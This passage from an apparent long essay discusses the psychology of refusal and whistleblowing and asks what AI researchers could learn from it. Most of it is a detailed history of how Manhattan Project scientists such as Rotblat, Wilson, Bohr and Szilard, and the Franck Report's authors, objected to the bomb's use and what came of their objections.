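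But belief in a mission can also lead people to refuse. In their own prison experiment, Haslam and Reicher randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners, and once the prisoners identified with one another as a group, they successfully challenged the guards. A researcher loyal to the mission could likewise turn against the company if she decides it has abandoned that mission, though she would have less reason to if she were loyal to the company itself.

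Grzyb and Dolinski think the evidence for engaged followership is very weak. They point out that the experimenter had promised volunteers they could leave whenever they liked, so telling them they had no choice broke that promise, which may be why they rebelled. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they thought the study was a commercial marketing test, with no noble purpose to believe in. The theory's supporters found that volunteers obeyed more in versions where outside judges expected them to identify with the experimenter, but *Shock Treatment* concedes that this evidence is "highly constrained", because Milgram never measured identification.

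A rival explanation for why people obey is that they dread confrontation. Milgram wrote that his volunteers feared seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude". Grzyb and Dolinski report that about 11% of people finished in versions where they could stop without a clash with the experimenter, compared with 55% in versions where they couldn't. Both explanations could be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. If fear of confrontation matters most, a lab could make refusal easier by letting staff decline a project without arguing with anyone.

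### Speaking up at work

Some people in ordinary jobs have the same fear. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They worried about damaging their reputations and relationships, and many thought speaking up would achieve nothing.

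The study closest to AI work is *It's about power* (2023), in which David Gray Widder, Derrick Zhen, Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their own ethical concerns. The engineers' concerns ranged from a single bug to whether their whole industry should exist, and common themes were military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. What they felt able to do depended on factors such as their finances, immigration status and employer's incentives, and even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need more collective power, and that helping them spot ethical problems isn't enough.

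Whistleblowing surveys cover a narrower kind of objection, the reporting of misconduct. The Ethics Resource Center found that about 59% of American employees who saw misconduct between 2000 and 2009 reported it. In a 2011 survey described in CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012), 45 of every 100 workers had seen wrongdoing, 29 of those 45 had reported it, and about six of the 29 said they had suffered retaliation. Among those who kept quiet, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason. These figures are old, but a more recent survey also found that people were afraid to report. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, surveyed more than 1,000 Americans for *Trust @Work* (2026), and a third said that fear of the consequences would keep them from reporting a problem.

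It is hard to predict who will report wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 26 samples with 18,781 people and found that people's characteristics and circumstances predicted whether they said they would report better than whether they actually did. We should therefore give less weight to a researcher's statement that she would resign over a dangerous model, however sincere she is. Findings are also mixed on whether people are less willing to report someone they are close to, according to *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022).

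The vast majority of whistleblowers only ever raise their concern inside their organisation, according to *Whistleblowing the inside story* by Public Concern at Work, a British charity that has advised more than 14,000 whistleblowers.

There are few reliable figures on how often the wrongdoing then stops. About three-quarters of the whistleblowers in the charity's study said that nothing had been done about the wrongdoing, but people are more likely to call an advice line when their employer has ignored them. *Whistleblowing statistics benchmark report 2025* (2025), from NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems, found that the typical organisation confirmed 46% of the reports it received in 2024. But confirming a report doesn't necessarily fix the problem, and organisations upheld only 18% of complaints about retaliation.

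Both sets of figures mostly concern acts that break a law or a company rule. An AI researcher who objects to a training run may have no violation to report, which also limits how much whistleblower law can protect her.

### How strong is the evidence for each condition?

Milgram's volunteers spent about an hour with a stranger who couldn't cut their pay or promote them, and Milgram expected authorities with those powers to get more obedience. AI researchers have pay and careers at stake, and they don't hear a victim protest, as Milgram's volunteers did. But they have months to think, and they can find another job without confronting anybody. We don't know which differences matter more, so we can't use the laboratory percentages to estimate how many researchers would refuse, though they are better evidence about which conditions help people refuse.

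The evidence is strongest for the effect of having an ally, because Milgram and Asch each varied this deliberately and found large effects in quite different tasks. Macmillan's psychology textbook gives an example from outside the laboratory, in which French villagers sheltered Jews during the Second World War at great risk and drew support from their pastors and one another. The villagers had also committed themselves to resisting before they knew how dangerous it would be. This fits the idea that early objections matter, but the experimental evidence for that idea is only a correlation.

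There is less direct evidence that setting a limit in advance helps people refuse. In one version of Milgram's experiment, the learner said at the start that he would take part only if he could leave when he wanted, and 16 of 40 volunteers still went to 450 volts. Haslam and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of this condition after allowing for other differences between the versions. The learner had also set this limit, not the volunteer. The evidence for personal plans is better. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests of plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that" and found that they considerably helped people reach their goals. But those goals were mostly things like exercising or studying, which no employer was pressing them to give up.

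People are probably more likely to refuse if they have somewhere else to go, though nobody has tested this in an AI lab. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that American workers made more safety complaints to the regulator when their states raised unemployment benefits, which suggests that people speak up more when losing a job would cost them less. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project in 1944, had a university post in Liverpool to return to. *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021) argues that technology workers have power because they are scarce, and this should be especially true of leading AI researchers. However, many of the jobs open to them are at rival labs, where they would be doing the same work they had refused to do.

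## Why did most Manhattan Project scientists carry on after Germany was out of the race?

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Their reasoning was a race argument, which holds that one should build a dangerous technology because a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. Refugees from Europe felt the fear most strongly, since they knew how good German physicists were and what Hitler might do with a bomb. By the end of 1944 Germany was out of the race. Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else stayed for the busiest months of the project.

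### What Alsos found, and who knew

The Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit was its scientific leader. Clues from Paris and Eindhoven led the mission to the University of Strasbourg in November 1944. The Concord Review's *a german bomb* (2023) describes agents searching laboratories and homes, arresting German scientists and pulling unburned scraps of paper from a stove chimney. Their main target was Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close collaborator of Germany's leading nuclear physicist, Werner Heisenberg. He was away but had left his calculations and letters behind. From these papers and other evidence, Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Germany had a small reactor research programme and had never attempted the industrial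 effort that a bomb required.

Some officials had suspected this for a year. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, traces how the fear faded:

- June 1942: Arthur Compton, head of the Met Lab, warns that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He has no intelligence to go on and simply assumes that the Germans know what the Americans know.
- End of 1943: British intelligence concludes that the German project is going nowhere, and tells the Americans.
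- January 1944: Groves answers that he can't accept this as final while any doubt remains.
- June 1944: Stimson tells a few members of Congress about the race with Germany, in the past tense.
- November 1944: Goudsmit reports his conclusion to Groves.
- Spring 1945: the Allies capture the German scientists and their equipment, which removes the last doubts.

Wellerstein thinks Groves wasn't entirely convinced that Germany was out of the race until that spring. Groves's biographer Stan Norris dates this to about the start of December 1944, in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working, and that it is unclear how many of them heard it. Groves's caution was reasonable up to a point, because failing to find a German bomb project didn't prove that there wasn't one. But he could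 have used the same doubt to justify almost anything until Germany surrendered.

The news that Germany was out of the race didn't slow the work, because the people in charge were no longer planning around Germany. *"Always" the Target?* (Makhijani, 1995) describes a meeting on 5 May 1943 at which Groves and four other senior officials discussed where to use the first bomb. The general view was that the target should be a Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. They thought the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. Makhijani calls this a blue-sky exercise, since nobody then knew when a bomb would be ready. But in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan, and in April 1945 Groves wrote to Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

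Groves's account may be neater than what happened. Wellerstein sees some signs that Roosevelt would have considered using a bomb on Germany if one had been ready in early 1945. Still, the scientists understood the target differently from their superiors. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani that he was amazed to learn of the 1943 discussion, because he had believed Germany remained the first target until it surrendered.

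Officials also had to account for the money. Jack Madigan of the War Department joked that Congress wouldn't investigate the project if it succeeded, and wouldn't investigate anything else if it failed. In his 1947 book *Alsos*, Goudsmit recalled telling an Army major it was wonderful that the Allies wouldn't need to use their own bomb. The major replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

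### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat explained himself forty years later in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the Nuclear Museum reprints in part as *Rotblat Account*. He had joined because, as he says in a passage that Miller (2005) quotes in *leaving manhatten project*, he had convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. He had never envisaged dropping it, even on the Germans.

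In March 1944 Rotblat was living at Los Alamos with James Chadwick, the head of the British team, when Groves came to dinner and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the fight against Germany, and Rotblat felt that Groves was betraying an ally. He told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Nuclear Museum) that he was too stunned to answer and that Chadwick said nothing either. Rotblat went on working, but with growing doubts. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr talked to him about a coming arms race between East and West. Rotblat also saw that the bomb required an enormous effort even from the United States, and thought it very unlikely that Germany could build one in the middle of a war.

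In October 1944 Chadwick told Rotblat that, according to intelligence, the Germans weren't working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave. Chadwick warned that this would cause trouble with the Americans, and soon reported that Peer de Silva, the head of security at Los Alamos, had a dossier on him. Agents had been following Rotblat for months and believed he planned to return to Britain, then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He had in fact been visiting a young woman in Santa Fe. He said he was helping her through some private trouble. Chadwick had approved the visits, but they broke a security rule. The agents' reports were full of dates and places that Rotblat could disprove, and de Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless.

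De Silva nevertheless forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to a 2005 note in The New York Review of Books, whose writer had corresponded with Rotblat, security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he did. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. On the scale of effects, his objection was at best heard, since Chadwick and de Silva knew of it and the project continued without him.

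In the essay, Rotblat gives the reasons his colleagues told him for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off the debate until peacetime. Some agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat ended, but feared for their careers if they said so. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, the scientists with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is one man's impression, based on conversations he had before he announced his departure and others long after the war.

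### How far to trust the essay

Rotblat warned readers that he had left out "extraneous personal elements", and that leaving them out didn't mean they were unimportant. His biographer Andrew Brown has tried to recover these details and argues, as Wellerstein reported in 2012, that the British in effect pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and Groves worried about foreigners taking bomb secrets home. In December 1944 a row broke out over French scientists attached to the project who wanted to visit their old chief, a Communist, in Paris. It suited Chadwick to simplify matters by removing anyone who wasn't British from his team.

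If Rotblat asked to leave within days of hearing the news in October, he asked before the French row gave Chadwick a reason to be rid of him. The row might then explain why he got permission, but not why he wanted to go. The October date depends on Rotblat's memory, and it surprised Sherwin because Alsos hadn't yet reached Strasbourg. But the British had written off the German project by the end of 1943, so Chadwick, as head of the British team, could well have heard something by October.

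Historians have also questioned Rotblat's account of the dinner. In 1985 he quoted Groves as saying that subduing the Soviets was "the real purpose" of the bomb, but in 1989 he made the weaker claim that Groves had called it "one purpose". Groves did hold roughly that view. He testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. Norris found that Groves visited Los Alamos twice in March 1944, so he had the opportunity to make the remark. Norris also points out that Rotblat stayed for another eight months. Rotblat said in his last years that the remark hadn't made him leave.

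Other details are shakier. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) finds that his papers contradict parts of his account. For example, he wrote that a box holding all his documents vanished on a train as he left America and never turned up, yet many of his Los Alamos papers survive in an archive in Cambridge. He also did not give up weapons-related work at once. According to Brown, he spent several years after the war teaching nuclear physics to people who he knew would join the British atomic programme.

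*The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) calls Rotblat's departure "far more complicated" than the essay suggests, "but no less noble". That seems about right. Rotblat left soon after learning that his reason for working on the bomb no longer applied. But his wife was missing, his nationality complicated his position, and he had a university to return to, so leaving was probably easier for him than it would have been for an American colleague with the same doubts.

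### Wilson's meeting

Robert Wilson, who led the research division at Los Alamos, had been a pacifist before the war. Between January and April 1945, he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", using the laboratory's name for the bomb. He describes the meeting in the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982. Oppenheimer warned him beforehand that Army security would make trouble for him. Wilson replied that it was none of the Army's business and invited Oppenheimer to come. About twenty people met in the building that housed the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

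Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and argued that they would organise the peace badly if they didn't know atomic bombs were possible. The scientists also distrusted the military, and suspected it would keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody had dramatically demonstrated it. They also reasoned that any other country could build a bomb if they could. By the end of the meeting, they generally agreed that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it.

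Wilson later called this a "rationalization". That is a bit harsh on the main idea, because the fear of secrecy was reasonable and governments can't control a weapon they haven't heard of. The timing is harder to defend. The conference was due to open on 25 April, and Wilson recalls in *A Reluctant Division Leader* that in March his division took on the measurements for the first test, which was then three or four months away. So he had reason to know that the bomb would not be ready when the delegates first met. The delegates finished in June, three weeks before the test. Wilson doesn't describe a second meeting to ask whether the argument still held.

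In the documentary *The Day After Trinity*, Wilson said he would like to think that he would have walked away when Germany was defeated, and couldn't understand why he hadn't. He said the idea was not in the air, and he knew of nobody who had suggested it or done it. This is odd, given the subject of his own meeting and the fact that Rotblat had worked in his cyclotron group. The most likely explanation is De Silva's ban, since the security office made sure that Rotblat's colleagues didn't find out he had refused to continue. Knowing might have influenced them, because in Milgram's experiments most volunteers stopped once they had seen two others refuse.

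### "Technically sweet"

Oppenheimer gave his most famous explanation in 1954, when the government was deciding whether to withdraw his security clearance. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but he later dropped his opposition. Asked why, he said that the 1949 design had made little technical sense, whereas the one Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam produced in 1951 was "technically sweet". When you see something like that, he said, you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after it works.

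He was explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb, though people often quote this as a confession about Los Alamos. His accusers suspected that he had earlier opposed the hydrogen bomb out of disloyalty, so it helped him to present the matter as one of engineering. But he went on to say, "That is the way it was with the atomic bomb," and added that he didn't think anybody had opposed making it. His testimony therefore supports what Rotblat said about curiosity, though it too is a recollection from years later.

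### Secrecy, deadlines and Oppenheimer

Groves ran the project by compartmentalisation, the rule that people should know only what they need for their own jobs. He had good security reasons for the rule, but it also kept the scientists out of any discussion of what their work was for. Besides Bethe, Makhijani asked Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who led the team that first isolated plutonium, and David Hawkins, Oppenheimer's assistant, about the Japanese target. Seaborg had thought in 1944 that the target would be Germany, and Hawkins said the scientists hadn't known about the 1943 discussion. Makhijani wonders how many would have quit if they had known, but nobody can answer that. Even Wilson, who went to Chicago about once a month as a courier and heard people there talking about a demonstration, didn't know that Met Lab scientists had formally proposed one to the government in the Franck Report.

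The Los Alamos staff also had very little time. In his memoir, Wilson describes a colleague stacking cubes of enriched uranium beside him, close to the point at which a chain reaction would start. Wilson noticed that the neutron counter, their only warning device, wasn't counting because nobody had switched on its power supply. A few more cubes could have killed them. He complained all the way up to Oppenheimer, but everybody was "hysterically busy" and he was due at the test site the next day, so he let it drop. Two men later died in similar experiments, and he wrote that the episode was still on his conscience. If he had no time to pursue a danger that had nearly killed him, he was unlikely to find time to question the purpose of the bomb. Scientists at the Met Lab objected more, which supports this explanation, because their main work was done by 1945 and they had time to think.

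Wilson's respect for Oppenheimer mattered too. He thought of Oppenheimer as a hero and said he always felt about a foot taller in his presence. When Wilson once asked why the Russians weren't involved in the project, Oppenheimer changed the subject. Deferring to Oppenheimer made some sense, because he was in touch with Groves and Washington and knew things his staff didn't. But he was also responsible for delivering the bomb, and at Wilson's meeting he was the main person arguing that they should finish it.

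The purpose of the work changed from deterring Germany to defeating Japan, and then to shaping the peace. Nobody had to decide whether to start a project for either new purpose, because the staff and buildings were in place and the work was under way. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief scientific adviser, told the president in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany, but nobody asked the scientists to consider the change.

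### Reasons and excuses

Most of the reasons for staying resemble one of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement, but several were also fair judgements on what people knew.

| Reason for staying | Closest mechanism | How well it stood up at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany might still get a bomb | Moral justification | Well until late 1944, and longer for anyone who hadn't heard the news |
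| The bomb would end the war with Japan and save lives | Moral justification, and advantageous comparison with an invasion | Well as a reason to finish the bomb, less well as a reason to leave its use to others |
| The peace had to take account of the bomb | Moral justification | Fairly well, except that the test would come too late for the conference |
| See whether it works, then debate its use | Distortion of consequences, by treating a weapon as an experiment | Badly, because the test left almost no time for debate |
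| Speaking up would damage my career | None, since it admits a motive and doesn't excuse the work | It was probably true, but it has no bearing on whether the work was right |
| Others should decide how to use it | Displacement of responsibility | Partly, since elected leaders should decide, but they needed to hear from the scientists |

The strongest argument for carrying on was the war with Japan. In the spring of 1945 Americans were dying in large numbers on Iwo Jima and Okinawa, and an invasion of Japan seemed likely to be worse. Scientists at Los Alamos had no way of knowing that Japanese diplomats were exploring ways to end the war. At least one of them acted on the argument, which suggests he wasn't just using it as an excuse to do interesting physics. George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives work, refused when Teller asked him to put part of his division onto the hydrogen bomb.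 Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eight* quotes him explaining that he was only interested in ending the war quickly.

Waiting for the test was a much worse plan, because officials had made the important decisions before it and the bombing of Hiroshima followed only three weeks later. Bethe recalled in *The Day after Trinity* that the first reaction to the bomb's success was a sense of fulfilment, and the second was "What have we done?" Scientists who postponed that question until after the war could no longer affect the decision to bomb Hiroshima.

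Leaving the decision to others is harder to judge. Few people would want physicists to overrule an elected government during a war. But the government could consider the scientists' views only if someone passed them on, and Wilson doesn't mention anyone at his meeting sending a message to anyone above Oppenheimer.

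## What did objectors inside the Manhattan Project try, and what came of it?

The scientists at Wilson's meeting kept their conclusions to themselves, but others tried to reach the people who would decide how to use the bomb. Between the spring of 1944 and August 1945, they sent memoranda, letters, a report and several petitions to generals, ministers and two presidents. Hardly any of them asked the government to stop building the bomb. *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Kirstein, 2001) argues that they wanted to influence how the United States used the bomb, not whether it did, and that officials and historians have made them sound more absolute than they were. The documents mostly support this view, and officials repeatedly turned down proposals that the objectors hadn't made.

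### Bohr, Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and learned in Britain how far the project had got. He expected a dangerous arms race with the Soviet Union after the war. To prevent it, he wanted Roosevelt to open private talks with Stalin about joint control of the bomb before it was ready. He thought Stalin might take an early approach as friendly advice but would see a later one as a threat.

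Few objectors have had better access to people in power than Bohr. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, supported him, and in Washington he knew Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who was close to Roosevelt. According to Oppenheimer's 1964 essay for The New York Review of Books, Frankfurter told Roosevelt about Bohr's ideas in early 1944, and Roosevelt sent an encouraging message for Bohr to take to London.

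Churchill kept Bohr waiting for five weeks and then, on 16 May, gave him half of the promised hour, according to johnw in *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons*. Churchill spent much of it bickering with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr could hardly speak. Churchill already knew about the idea of nuclear weapons and had been writing about them since 1927, as the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb* recounts, but he had no interest in approaching the Soviets.

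Bohr tried again in writing. *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944) praises the American factories, compares the physicists with alchemists, and assures Churchill that responsibility rests with "the statesmen alone". Well into the letter, Bohr remarks that the bomb has taken less effort than people expected, which bears on "an eventual competition", but he never mentions the Soviet Union. Churchill had missed Bohr's point in person and wouldn't have found it in the letter. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

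Roosevelt saw Bohr on 26 August, and Bohr came away greatly encouraged. Three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park and initialled a short note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). In it they rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" about the project, although Bohr had proposed only a private talk with one government. They also agreed that they might use the bomb on Japan, and ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr wasn't leaking information to the Russians. McGowan reports that Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr "ought to be confined".

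Vannevar Bush misunderstood Bohr too. On 22 September Roosevelt asked Bush and Cherwell whether Bohr was trustworthy, and both vouched for him. But in his record of the meeting, *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), Bush summed up Bohr's ideas as immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace that Britain and America would jointly maintain, the last of which is close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted.

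At the same meeting, Roosevelt asked whether the United States should use the bomb on the Japanese or only threaten them with it after a test at home. Bush thought Bohr's visit had prompted the question. Bush (1944) says in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that he told him the matter needed careful discussion but could wait "for quite a time", and that Roosevelt agreed. The meeting, ten months before the first test, was probably the best chance anyone had to get a president to consider alternatives to bombing a city.

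Bohr wrote another memorandum in March 1945, but Roosevelt died soon afterwards and may never have read it. Bush passed Bohr's papers to Stimson, who never met Bohr. According to the State Department's notes to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park agreement after Roosevelt's death, and Stimson had to ask the British for one.

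Bohr's plan might well have failed even if Roosevelt and Churchill had understood it. Oppenheimer admired Bohr, but wrote that nothing he knew about Stalin gave "any shred of hope". But the secrecy Churchill was protecting was worth less than he thought, since Soviet spies were already reporting on the project.

### Szilard and Byrnes

In the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, Leo Szilard, chief physicist at the Met Lab, began to question what the work was still for. He wrote a memorandum to Roosevelt that warned of an arms race, suggested delaying the use of the bomb and asked for a cabinet-level committee that would listen to scientists. Einstein wrote him a letter of introduction, although secrecy rules prevented Szilard from telling him what the memorandum said.

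Szilard tells the story in his *Reminiscences*. Eleanor Roosevelt had given him an appointment for 8 May. He showed the memorandum to Arthur Compton, the head of the Met Lab, expecting a scolding for bypassing the proper channels, but Compton said he hoped the president would read it. Within five minutes of returning to his office, Szilard learned that Roosevelt was dead. He knew nobody who could reach Truman, but he reasoned that a project so large must employ somebody from Kansas City, where Truman had started in politics. Three days later he had an appointment at the White House.

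Truman's secretary sent Szilard to James Byrnes, a former senior official then living as a private citizen in South Carolina. Szilard went at the end of May with Walter Bartky, the Met Lab's associate director, and the chemist Harold Urey. He told Byrnes that using the bomb on Japan could soon make Russia an atomic power. Byrnes replied that, according to Groves, Russia had no uranium. Szilard pointed out that low-grade ore would do, and that such a large country was bound to have some.

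Szilard also wanted to delay even testing the bomb until the government had a policy for it. Byrnes answered that the project had cost two billion dollars and Congress would expect to see results. Szilard later conceded that Byrnes had a point, because governments don't form policies without pressure, and a secret bomb would have created none. They disagreed most about Russia. Byrnes thought the bomb might make the Russians easier to deal with in Eastern Europe, and reminded Szilard that he came from Hungary. Szilard was "completely flabbergasted" by the idea that rattling the bomb would help.

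Byrnes was Truman's personal representative on the committee advising on the bomb and would soon be Secretary of State, though Szilard had thought he might be about to take charge of uranium research. So Szilard had reached one of the few people who could have changed the policy, but his main argument was about an effect on Russia that Byrnes expected to be useful.

The Army was furious, and Groves summoned Bartky to tell him that Szilard had committed a grave breach of security. According to Szilard, Compton calmed things down by appointing a committee under the physicist James Franck to discuss the use of the bomb. Gosling instead traces the committee to a briefing Compton gave his staff on 2 June, though both accounts could be true.

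### The Franck Report

The government had largely settled the question before Franck's committee signed its report on 11 June. Stimson had set up the Interim Committee to advise him on the bomb, with a Scientific Panel of Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 1 June the Interim Committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

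Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argue in *The Franck Report* that America could not keep its nuclear monopoly, because Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and no country could control all the world's uranium. A larger stockpile would not protect America either, because an enemy could destroy its crowded cities in a surprise attack. Safety therefore required an international agreement, which depended on trust, and other countries would hardly trust a government that had built the bomb in secret, used it suddenly and then proposed to ban it.

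They therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might still use it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

They also argued that if an agreement was impossible, an arms race would start once other countries knew the bomb worked, so America should keep it hidden and build up its lead. This strengthened the case against a surprise attack, which looked unwise whether or not an agreement was possible. But it left Stimson to choose between showing the bomb to everyone and showing it to nobody, and that choice depended on a diplomatic forecast the scientists weren't in a position to make.

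The Franck Report's technical forecast was good. It predicted that other nations would need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The report's argument about Japan was weaker, because Franck and colleagues doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight but didn't explain how a demonstration would. They were mainly concerned with the postwar world, while the officials they hoped to persuade were trying to end the war.

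Compton sent the report to George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, with a covering note. According to Kirstein, Compton argued in the note that delay would lead to more deaths, and he said the report called for a ban on using the bomb in war but left out the conditions under which the scientists would accept its use. On 26 June Harrison told Stimson that the scientists opposed using the bomb against any enemy "at this time", and he too left out the conditions. Szilard never found out whether the report itself reached Stimson.

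### The Scientific Panel's answer

On 16 June, the Scientific Panel gave its view in a two-page report, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel acknowledged that scientists disagreed, but said it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. In the final paragraph, it disclaimed any special competence in political, social or military problems.

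That paragraph is hard to reconcile with the advice before it. Oppenheimer admitted in 1954 that the panel "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan and had assumed an invasion was inevitable because officials had told them so. Oppenheimer and Compton also ran two of the project's laboratories, so they were judging an objection to a programme they were responsible for delivering.

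Still, the panel had good reasons for doubting that a demonstration would work. Lawrence had himself suggested one over lunch at the Interim Committee's meeting on 31 May. According to Gosling, the objections were that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a failed demonstration would waste the shock of surprise. There were also very few bombs. A demonstration probably wouldn't have persuaded Japan to surrender, since even on 9 August, three days after Hiroshima and with Soviet troops already attacking, its six most senior leaders were still evenly split over whether to hold out for better terms.

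But this answers only whether a demonstration would end the war. Franck and colleagues were asking how to introduce the bomb without ruining the chance of controlling it. The panel addressed that in a sentence or two, saying it sided with colleagues who thought military use would improve international prospects.

One of the panel's recommendations did have an effect. The panel wanted the United States to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to invite suggestions for cooperation. On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed that Truman should mention the weapon to the Russians at the Potsdam conference, according to OSTI, the US government's office for scientific and technical information. At Potsdam, Truman dismissed his interpreter to keep things casual and told Stalin that America had a powerful new weapon. Oppenheimer wrote that this was "carrying casualness rather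 far".

### Bard's memorandum

Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, had gone along with the committee's recommendation on 1 June. On 27 June he sent Harrison a one-page memorandum saying that Japan should have two or three days' warning. He had come to suspect that the Japanese government was looking for a way to surrender. He suggested that American envoys meet Japanese representatives on the China coast after Potsdam, tell them something about the bomb and Russia's position, and offer whatever assurances Truman chose to give about the emperor.

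Bard's proposal was the most practical, because he explained how a warning might lead to surrender. In *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 article based on the project's secret files, Knebel and Bailey found that his dissent was one of the few that apparently reached Truman. Bard left his post on 1 July and then saw the president. According to the historian Alice Kimball Smith, whose account appears in Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Bard argued that the naval blockade made an invasion unnecessary, and Truman assured him that he had considered the invasion carefully. If her account is right, they talked mostly about the invasion and gave little attention to a warning.

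Knebel and Bailey report that George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, also wanted a warning before the bomb was used, as Bard did. In September 1944, more than eight months before the Franck Report, Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, urged Stimson to demonstrate the bomb, either in America or over enemy territory, before using it on Japan.

### The poll

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who by then directed the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. Daniels polled 150 of them on 12 July, and he and Compton published the results in 1948.

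| What should the United States do? | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at the lowest cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
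| Hold a public demonstration, but don't use the bomb militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The phrase "military demonstration in Japan" was ambiguous. Someone voting for it might have pictured a bomb on an isolated naval base, but an official could say that Hiroshima was the military demonstration and that Japan had three days to surrender before Nagasaki. Compton told the Army that a military demonstration was the strong favourite and matched his own preference.

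The totals can also be presented in different ways. Compton later wrote that 87% had supported military use, at least if other means failed, which is the sum of the first three rows. A critic of the bombing can add up the last four rows and say, just as correctly, that 85% rejected the most militarily effective use as a first step. The poll does show that few Met Lab scientists wanted either to renounce the bomb altogether or to leave its first use entirely to the military.

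### The petitions

By July Szilard no longer expected to change the decision. He wanted scientists to put their moral opposition on record, since the Franck Report had argued mainly from American interests. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), he reminded colleagues that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not risking their lives to speak out against the Nazis. The scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure. He thought the public's ignorance of the bomb increased the responsibility of those who knew about it.

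Leo Szilard's first draft appears in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945). Some colleagues said they would sign something milder, and he rewrote it as *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945).

| | 3 July draft | 17 July version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bomb | A means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities" | A "new means of destruction" |
| Ordinary bombing of Japan | Uses methods Americans condemned when Germany used them on England | Not mentioned |
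| Main warning | More ruthlessness, and an era of devastation | An era of devastation, with American cities in danger too |
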